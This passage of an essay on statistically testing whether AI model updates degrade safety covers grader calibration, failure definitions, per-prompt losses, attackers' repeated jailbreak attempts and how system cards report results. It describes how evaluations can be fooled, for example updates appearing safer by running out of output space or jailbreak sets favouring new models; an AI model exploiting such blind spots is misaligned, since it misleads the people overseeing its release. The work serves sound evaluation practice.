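with half of the error level for each bound. In the example above, the understatement is 1 point, so calibration would expose the hidden loss if the sample was large enough.

Lonkar simulated series of ten candidates, some of them 10 points worse than the current version, with a grader that overrated every candidate by 25 points. At least one harmful candidate passed in 2,997 of 3,000 series without calibration, and in none with it. But when the calibration prompts were unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 5 points instead of 25, at least one harmful candidate passed in every series.

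The bound can require a very large amount of data. Lonkar's formula requires 16,913 test items and 67,651 calibration items for each measure if the first candidate in a series clears the threshold by 10 points. If the candidate clears it by only 1 point, both numbers are 100 times as large. The calibration set is larger because Hoeffding's inequality depends on the range of the values, and the gap between two differences can range from −2 to 2.

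These numbers undermine the proposal in its present form. If the panel judged both models on about 3,700 items, the same inequality would give a valid test with the same error level and power, without a grader. Calibration saves human work only if the grader distorts the comparison on fewer prompts than the models disagree on and the method accounts for the variance. If the models disagree on 1.6% of prompts and the grader distorts 0.4%, then by the normal formula, calibration needs about a quarter as many human-judged prompts as a direct test. A developer who can do neither can still have people check a few hundred answers from each model without knowing which model wrote them. That would reveal a large difference in error rates, but probably not the 1% difference in the table.

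### What counts as unsafe

Even a perfect grader needs a definition of failure, and that definition can determine the result. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model may work through a harmful request in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer. Whether that counts as a failure depends partly on who can read the reasoning. Companies that sell access to a model usually hide its reasoning, but anyone who runs an open model can see it.

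Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured both. They ran Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off and on, with the same weights, on about 1,600 harmful prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, switching reasoning on had these effects:

| What counts as a failure | Increase (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
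| Harm in the final answer | 1.72 | 0.06 to 3.44 | 0.0535 |
| Harm in the reasoning or the answer | 5.20 | 3.43 to 6.97 | below 10⁻⁷ |

With a tolerance of 4 points, the change would pass under the narrower definition and fail under the broader one. The broader definition can only count against the reasoning mode, since the other mode writes no reasoning that could contain harm. Comparing the modes under the broader definition is fair if users can read the reasoning, but not if they see only the answer.

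Missing answers raise a similar problem. One reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of the prompts in one benchmark, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, although running out of space is not the same as refusing. An update that made a model run out of space more often could therefore make it appear safer.

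The choice of judge also partly determines what counts as unsafe. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues' main judge found unsafe answers on 3.4% of prompts for GPT-5.5 and 5.7% for the small Qwen2.5-1.5B. The benchmark's own judge, which checks whether the answer fulfils the request, reversed the order, with 17.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.1% for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Counting refusals is easier than judging harm, but it does not measure harm, because a model can refuse often and still give dangerous help when it answers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four large models on Chinese safety questions and reports that refusal rates alone do not explain which models gave more unsafe answers.

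The developer should set both the definition and the tolerance before the test. If several definitions matter, the developer can require the candidate to pass under each of them. As with slices, each test can then use the full 5% error level.

### An average that hides individual losses

Repaired failures offset new ones, so an update with 10 new failures and 6 repaired ones has the same observed degradation as one with 100 new failures and 96 repaired ones. The second update has a wider interval, but with enough prompts it will also pass, even though it is much worse for the people who relied on the 100 answers that went wrong.

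A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, looked for negative flips in two pairs of successive models, using 2,000 multiple-choice questions and ten answers per question from each model. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, but Cacioli classed 12.7% of the questions as reliably worse for Qwen. The paper's counts for Llama are inconsistent and put the share between 10% and 14%. The losses were partly concentrated by subject. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and Qwen 3 at law, while each improved in the other three subjects.

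"Reliably" is too strong for some of these changes. Cacioli applied one standard error to all questions, so a change of two correct answers out of ten was enough to count as reliable. On a question that a model gets right half the time, two batches of ten answers from the same model would differ by at least that much about half the time. The number of Qwen questions that got worse was also no higher than when Cacioli randomly swapped the version labels. The size of the changes is better evidence. At least half of the Qwen questions that changed did so by nine or ten answers out of ten, which chance can't plausibly explain. The study measured accuracy in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and refusals may change at a different rate.

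Finding the questions affected by an update requires several answers to each question. When Cacioli compared the Llama models using one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next token, the comparison missed 42% of the questions classed as changed, and a quarter of the questions it flagged were classed as unchanged.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) prove in *Beyond Average Safety* that a limit on the mean degradation still allows some share of prompts to get much worse. For example, if the limit is 1 percentage point, an update that raises the probability of failure by 25 points on 4% of prompts and changes nothing else meets the limit, because its mean degradation is exactly 1 point.

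The proof assumes that results don't improve on any prompt. In that case, if the mean degradation is 1 point, at most 1/25, or 4%, of prompts can get worse by 25 points or more. Real updates also improve results on some prompts, and then the mean no longer limits this share. For example, if 30% of prompts get worse by 25 points, another 30% improve by 25, and the rest don't change, the mean degradation is zero.

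Entesari and Fazlyab's remedy is to fine-tune the model under a limit on the share of prompts whose degradation exceeds a threshold. They measure degradation by how much less likely the model becomes to write a given safe answer, not by counting failures. A developer could similarly add a second tolerance to a release test, for the share of prompts on which the failure probability rises by more than, say, 20 percentage points. Estimating this share requires many answers per prompt. A separate limit on new failures would require fewer, although randomness in the answers will make even an unchanged model appear to have some new failures.

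### When use differs from the test

A bound applies to the population that the test prompts came from. Suppose an update makes a model 0.2 points worse on requests about fraud and 3 points worse on requests about self-harm. If 10% of the test prompts concern self-harm and the rest concern fraud, the overall degradation is 0.48 points, within a tolerance of 1.2 points. If self-harm makes up 40% of these requests in real use, the degradation is 1.32 points, which exceeds the tolerance.

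Testing each slice separately protects against this kind of shift, because if the degradation is below 1.2 points on every slice, it is below 1.2 points for any mixture of them. But it doesn't protect against kinds of requests that no slice contains, or against settings that differ from those tested. Latif and colleagues found that one model's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench stayed between 3.0% and 4.1% at temperatures up to 1.0, then rose to 8.3% at 1.3.

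Some developers test on live traffic, which can change during the test. Balachandran tested a confidence sequence on replayed data with two artificial patterns of drift. Without drift, the 95% sequence almost never excluded the true degradation. When the traffic changed smoothly, the sequence excluded the running average of the degradation at some point in 6.4% of 715 replays. With abrupt bursts, it did so in 15.9%, about three times the permitted rate. The guarantee assumes that the degradation stays constant, so these results don't contradict it.

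Balachandran's remedy is to restart the sequence every 2,000 messages, so that each interval describes only recent traffic. On a subset of the replays with bursts, the error rate fell from 15.6% to 6.5%. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the 15.6% is a rate per replay and the 6.5% is a rate per window, and each replay contained 20 windows. Restarting also discards earlier data, so each interval is wider and the developer needs more labels to reach a decision.

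Lonkar adds a limited release, in which a candidate that passes the test handles only a small part of the traffic at first, with restricted permissions and stopping rules that the developer sets in advance. This can reveal problems that the test prompts missed. The developer can restore the old version if something goes wrong, but can't take back an email that an agent has already sent.

### One checkpoint or the training method

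The bound also applies only to the specific set of weights, or checkpoint, that the evaluators tested. Retraining with a different random seed produces a different model, which the old bound does not cover. When Balachandran retrained language models with new seeds, some of the new versions were truly less accurate than the ones they would have replaced.

Research papers often blur the distinction between evidence about one checkpoint and evidence about the training method. Latif and colleagues propose a method for restoring safety and report that it lowered the rate of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, with a 95% interval for the change of −7.6 to −3.5 percentage points. They state that they computed the interval by resampling the prompts, with a single training run for each method. The interval is good evidence that this checkpoint was safer on such prompts, but it doesn't measure how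 much the result would vary if someone else repeated the training.

To make a claim about the method, a developer has to train several models and treat each one as a single observation. Suppose five runs of the same fine-tuning recipe give degradations of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.3 points, each measured on so many prompts that sampling error is negligible. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.47. With only five runs, the multiplier for a one-sided 95% bound is 2.13 instead of 1.645, so

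upper bound on the average degradation = 0.5 + 2.13 × 0.47/√5 = 0.95 points.

The recipe would pass with a tolerance of 1.2, even though one of the five models exceeds it. A 95% upper bound for the next model trained this way is about 1.6 points. Both bounds assume that results from different runs are roughly normally distributed, and five values are too few to confirm this. More test prompts would not lower either bound. The developer therefore needs to test each checkpoint it plans to release, even after the recipe has passed.

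### Rare severe harm and determined attackers

Lonkar acknowledges that an average score represents rare catastrophes poorly, which is another reason to give the most serious failures their own tolerance or prohibit them absolutely.

Even a strict tolerance can allow a lot of harm. A test of 3,000 prompts that finds no new failures can't rule out a failure rate just below 0.1%. On a service that receives a million such requests a month, that rate would mean almost 1,000 dangerous answers a month. For the worst harms, the developer therefore needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's refusals, such as a separate filter or restricted access.

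Attackers are a harder problem because they try one wording after another until something works, rather than drawing prompts at random. In Latif and colleagues' experiments, rewording harmful requests exposed many more failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1% against the baseline and 0.2% against the candidate, independently of the others. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once.

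| Attempts | Baseline | Candidate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 8.6 |
| 500 | 39.4% | 63.2% | 23.9 |

A difference of 0.1 points would fall within almost any tolerance used in this field, yet someone willing to make 500 attempts would succeed far more often against the candidate than against the baseline. Once an attacker finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the average over random prompts no longer matters to them.

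Evaluators can test for some of this by attacking both models on the same list of requests, with the same number of attempts per request, and counting a request as a failure if any attempt succeeds. The paired methods then apply, with each request as one item, but the bound covers only that way of attacking and that number of attempts. The attackers also have to search for attacks against each model separately. A collection of jailbreaks kept because they worked on the baseline will make almost any new model look safer, since it contains none of the attacks that work only on the new model.

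## How should the bound be reported, and what do developers report now?

If a developer reports only "1.06 points, within tolerance", readers can't tell which versions it compared, how many prompts it used, whether it chose the tolerance before seeing the results, or how many other candidates failed first. These details fit in a short table. The one below is for the 1,000-prompt example, with invented versions, dates and settings.

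| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline and candidate | Version 3.0, as in use on 10 March; version 3.1, final weights |
| Settings | Temperature 1, same instructions, one answer per prompt, same judge for both |
| Items and groups | 1,000 harmful prompts, none related, so 1,000 groups |
| Failure rates | Baseline 2.0% (20 prompts), candidate 2.4% (24 prompts) |
| New and repaired failures | 10 new, 6 repaired |
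| Degradation | 0.4 points |
| Upper bound | 1.14 points, one-sided 95% |
| Method | Score interval for paired data, chosen on 3 March |
| Tolerance | 1.2 points, fixed on 3 March, a week before the test |
| Remaining margin | 0.06 points |
| Candidates and looks | One candidate on these prompts, results read once |
| Decision | Release version 3.1 |

The bound comes from the score interval because 16 discordant prompts are too few for the normal formula, which gives 1.06 points. The score interval gives just under 1.135 points. A developer should always round an upper bound up, so the reported figure should be 1.14, not 1.13.

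Many readers will see only the verdict, which needs two sentences:

> On 1,000 harmful prompts, version 3.1 gave unsafe answers 0.4 percentage points more often than version 3.0, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.14 points on the true increase. The bound is below the tolerance of 1.2 points set before the test, so version 3.1 will replace version 3.0.

If the bound were 1.3 points, the second sentence should read, "The test did not show that the increase was below 1.2 points, so version 3.0 stays in use." It would be wrong to write that the test showed version 3.1 to be unsafe.

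### Why each entry matters

A model's name doesn't identify the version tested, because developers change models after launch. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI compares its new models with the latest versions of its older ones, and warns that the older models' safety scores may differ from those published at launch. So adding up the differences reported in successive cards doesn't reliably give the total change over several releases.

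Test settings can also change a score. One test in the card measures how often a model avoids accidentally overwriting a user's data. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them. If the older model was still tested with those instructions, the difference in scores may reflect the change in instructions as well as the change in model.

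*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) is a theoretical paper, with no experiments, about using AI to check the security of computer systems. It gives a longer list of things to declare before a comparison, including the population of tasks, the model versions, the computing budget, the deadlines and the main quantity to estimate. It also recommends keeping failed runs, timeouts and refusals to give a verdict visible in the results. A safety evaluator should keep missing answers visible too.

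A report should give the number of groups as well as the number of items, because related items carry less information than independent ones. Miller suggests printing both, for instance 2,500 questions in 250 groups for MGSM, a mathematics test with translated problems.

The counts of new and repaired failures are probably the most useful figures to report. With these counts and the number of independent prompts, a reader can recompute the bound using another method or confidence level, or compare it with a stricter tolerance. Miller instead recommends reporting the correlation between the two models' scores, which lets a reader calculate the paired standard error from the models' separate standard errors. This is enough for the normal formula, but the exact and score methods require the counts.

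The two failure rates let readers see that a rise of 0.4 points is a 20% increase, and judge whether the baseline was safe enough. The method needs its own entry because different methods can give bounds from 1.06 to 8.1 points on the same counts. Readers can use the date the tolerance was set and the number of candidates to check whether the 5% error rate still holds.

### Wording that claims too much

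The most common mistake is to present "no significant regression" as evidence of safety. O'Hare (2026), in *The Copy Ceiling*, avoids this with the heading "no regression detected, equivalence not established". O'Hare built a system that adds passages from a specialised knowledge base to a language model's prompt, and tested whether it made answers worse on questions about other subjects. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5, and O'Hare set an equivalence margin of 0.25 points in either direction before the test.

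With one model, the average score rose by 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.13. This lies inside the margin, so O'Hare claims that there was no regression. (Even this result is weak, as O'Hare notes. The answers tied on 58 of the 60 questions, with scores close to the maximum, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.)

A second test used five models. Its worst case, which O'Hare had also specified in advance, covered unrelated questions to which the system had added passages by mistake. On 40 such pairs of answers, the score fell by 0.23, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.05. The interval contains zero, but also losses more than twice the margin. Averaged over all the questions in this test, the score fell by only 0.05, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.00, so a reader who saw only the average would have thought that the system had passed.

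When a developer reports a loss as "not significant" without giving an interval, readers can still work out a rough bound. The interval around a non-significant loss includes zero, and most such intervals are roughly symmetrical, so the upper end is at least about twice the observed loss. In O'Hare's worst case, this rule puts the upper end at 0.46 or more, and the actual upper end was 0.63.

*When Does Action Credit Need Updating?* (Yang and Huang, 2026) gives readers nearly everything they need. When an AI agent's policy changes, its old estimates of how well each action works may become outdated, and the paper's method selects which ones to measure again. Yang and Huang compared this method with a simpler one on regret, which is how much the agent loses by not choosing the best action. The new method's average regret was 0.00004 higher, with a 95% interval from −0.00010 to 0.00018, and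 the paper prints the tolerance of 0.0005 beside this result. Yang and Huang fixed the tolerance and the analysis before reading the results.

Readers can see that the remaining margin is 0.00032. The paper also gives the benefit that would justify a small loss, a 39.4% reduction in the number of new steps the agent has to take. The simpler method's average regret was 0.00669, so the tolerance allows an increase of about 7.5%, and readers can decide whether that is strict enough.

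Readers can't make this check from Miller's suggested table for comparing two models, because it doesn't include a tolerance. For each benchmark, the table gives the difference, its standard error, a 95% interval and the correlation. In Miller's fictional data, a model called Galleon scores 2.7 points lower than one called Dreadnought on MGSM, with an interval from −6.1 to 0.7. Miller correctly describes the difference as not significant. But if Galleon were an update to Dreadnought, a developer should release it if they could accept a loss of 7 points, but not if they could accept only 3. Miller designed the table for comparing models in general, and adding a column for the tolerance would make it suitable for release decisions.

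Some mistakes are harder to spot because the number is correct but its confidence level is mislabeled. By the normal formula, the two-sided 95% interval in the 1,000-prompt example has an upper limit of 1.18 points. A developer who reports this as a one-sided 95% bound overstates the possible loss, and with a tolerance of 1.1 would reject a candidate that should have passed. Reporting the one-sided 95% bound of 1.06 as a 97.5% bound is more dangerous because it understates the possible loss.

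Another mistake is to conclude that two models are equally safe because their separate intervals overlap. Suppose the candidate fails on all 20 prompts that the baseline fails on, and on 20 others. The 95% interval for the failure rate is 1.1% to 2.9% for the baseline and 2.8% to 5.2% for the candidate, so the two overlap. But the paired difference is 2.0 points, with an interval from about 1.1 to 2.9, well above zero. The one-sided 95% bound is about 2.7 points, more than twice the tolerance. Comparing the separate intervals ignores that both models failed on the same 20 prompts.

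Writing the result as "0.4 ± 0.4" can also mislead. If the second number is a standard error, a reader who takes it for the half-width of a 95% interval will think the loss is at most 0.8 points. But 0.8 is only about a one-sided 84% bound, and the one-sided 95% bound is 1.06 points.

Rounding can reverse a decision. With 12 new failures and 7 repaired ones, the normal formula gives a bound of 1.217 points, which exceeds the 1.2-point tolerance, so the candidate fails. Rounded to one decimal place, the bound is 1.2 and appears to match the tolerance.

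### What existing standards ask for

Standards for reporting AI evaluations already cover part of the table. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, requires at least a measure of statistical uncertainty with each summary result, and a confidence level for any confidence interval. For full credit, the developer must also give the number of runs. The standard includes these requirements so that outsiders can judge whether a difference between two models is larger than the noise.

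A developer can meet that requirement by printing "95% CI" beside each model's score. This is much better than printing the scores alone, but it can lead readers to check whether the intervals overlap. An interval for the difference between the scores would be more useful to them.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks more of developers, who should explain which sources of uncertainty, including item sampling and grader variation, they considered and which they left out. They should also name the statistical method, such as a paired comparison or a clustered summary, and its assumptions. The paper also asks about the practical significance of the scores. This comes close to asking for a tolerance, but a developer could decide what is practically significant after seeing the results.

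In at least one field, most published results would not meet even the weaker requirement. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI systems used in hiring. Of 28 reports of results, 21 (75%) gave only a point estimate. Four gave some measure of variability with every result, and only one of those used confidence intervals. This is a small sample from one field, but hiring studies, like comparisons of a model update with its baseline, have to compare failure rates, in their case between groups of people.

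### What OpenAI's system cards report

Developers describe a new model's safety tests in a public document called a system card. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 makes several comparisons with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The table gives one result from each of four tests for Sol, the largest of the three new models. Higher is better in the first three rows, and lower is better in the last.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Allowance for chance | OpenAI's description |
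|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult prompts: gore | 0.800 | 0.708 | None printed | The exception to similar performance |
| Image inputs: extremism | 0.986 | 0.975 | Significance, in words only | Minor regressions not significant |
| Avoiding accidental data loss | 0.88 | 0.83 | None printed | "Slightly below" GPT-5.5 |
| Simulated use: sexual content | 0.05% | 0.07% | Fisher's exact test at 10% | Notable relative rise, low absolute rate |

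The accompanying text gives no confidence bound on any of these differences and no numerical tolerance.

Failures to avoid data loss rose from 12% to 17%, an increase of about 40%, and violations involving sexual content rose by a similar proportion. OpenAI calls the relative rise in sexual content "notable" and the score for data loss "slightly below" the previous model's, although the rise was 5 points for data loss and only 0.02 for sexual content. There may be good reasons for this, since the harms are different, but to interpret these descriptions, readers would need to know how large a rise OpenAI was prepared to accept in each.

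The gore result illustrates how much the number of items matters. The card's table doesn't give that number, but every gore score in it matches a multiple of 1/65 to three decimal places. This suggests that the test had 65 conversations, or a multiple of 65. If it had 65, Sol failed on 19 and GPT-5.5 on 13. Treating the two sets of results as separate samples gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 22 points on the loss, and a two-sided interval that includes zero. A paired analysis might be more precise, but it needs the numbers of new and repaired failures.

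The fall is probably real, because the two smaller GPT-5.6 models scored even lower, at 0.600 and 0.585. OpenAI points out that ChatGPT has extra protection against gore for users identified as possibly under 18. OpenAI's gore policy is also narrow and doesn't cover help with violence, so a fairly large tolerance might be reasonable here.

A test this small can't give much reassurance about the other categories either. If two models agreed on all 65 conversations in a category, the exact upper bound on the loss would still be about 4.5 points. Performance on such a test can therefore look "similar" despite a change that would matter for a more serious harm.

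OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult prompts don't represent normal use. The prompts also tend to favour a new model over the baseline, because OpenAI built the set around cases that its existing models handled badly. A collection of jailbreaks that worked on the baseline has the same bias, so on either set a fall in score is more worrying than it looks and a rise is less impressive.

For image inputs, OpenAI writes that "Minor regressions are not statistically significant." Luna, the smallest new model, scored 0.966 on extremism, 2.0 points below GPT-5.5's 0.986. If the statement covers this result, the confidence interval for the change includes zero and also extends to a loss of at least about 4 points. The data would then be compatible with Luna failing on more than 5% of these inputs, compared with an observed 1.4% for GPT-5.5.

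The simulation of normal use is the most careful of the four tests. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model write a new final answer to each. An automated system labelled the answers, and OpenAI compared the resulting rates with those from a simulation of GPT-5.5. It reports the rates per 100,000 conversation turns, which suits rare failures. OpenAI also compared its simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's actual behaviour and found a typical error of a factor of 1.2.

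OpenAI used a two-sided test at the 10% level to decide which changes were unlikely to be noise. It did not correct for the number of categories, which was the cautious choice. But for categories with no significant change, readers don't learn how large an increase the data can rule out.

For sexual content, where the increase was significant, readers can work out a rough upper bound. The interval excludes zero, so its upper end is less than about twice the observed rise, or 0.04 points. The new model would therefore pass with a tolerance of 0.05 points. If the tolerance were a 50% increase, which is 0.025 points here, the published figures wouldn't show whether the model passes. OpenAI concludes that the model "meets our safety bar in this area" but gives no number for the bar. Readers can't tell whether it was a limit set before the test or a judgement made afterwards.

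OpenAI considered pairing but reports, in a footnote on the simulation's accuracy, that paired intervals barely differed from unpaired ones and complicated the mathematics. The small difference is plausible for that check, which compared two sets of answers from the same model, because failures were rare and probably mostly random. Pairing may narrow the intervals more on the difficult prompts, where the two models being compared are likely to fail on some of the same conversations.

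OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers its next flagship model, is a partial improvement. It gives 95% intervals for the share of jailbreak attacks that each model resisted. The intervals account for chance but not for the choice of attacks, which OpenAI generated by instructing other models to break its earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledges that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are to be expected. Half of the attacks came from a model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, which helps to show that Astra hasn't merely learned to resist one attacker but doesn't make the comparison with older models fair.

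On image inputs, OpenAI again describes a fall in the hate category as "not statistically significant". The card does have a dated change log, which other developers should copy. On 22 September, for example, OpenAI replaced Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had run the evaluations with the wrong configuration. Anyone who compared the models using the original scores can see from the log that they need to check their conclusions.

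These two cards come from one company, so they can't show how common such reporting is. Public cards are also summaries. OpenAI describes an internal process in which alignment tests can block a model from being used within the company, so it may well have numerical limits that it doesn't publish and outsiders can't check. OpenAI scores old and new models on the same benchmarks, so it could probably also report the new and repaired failures in each category without running more tests.
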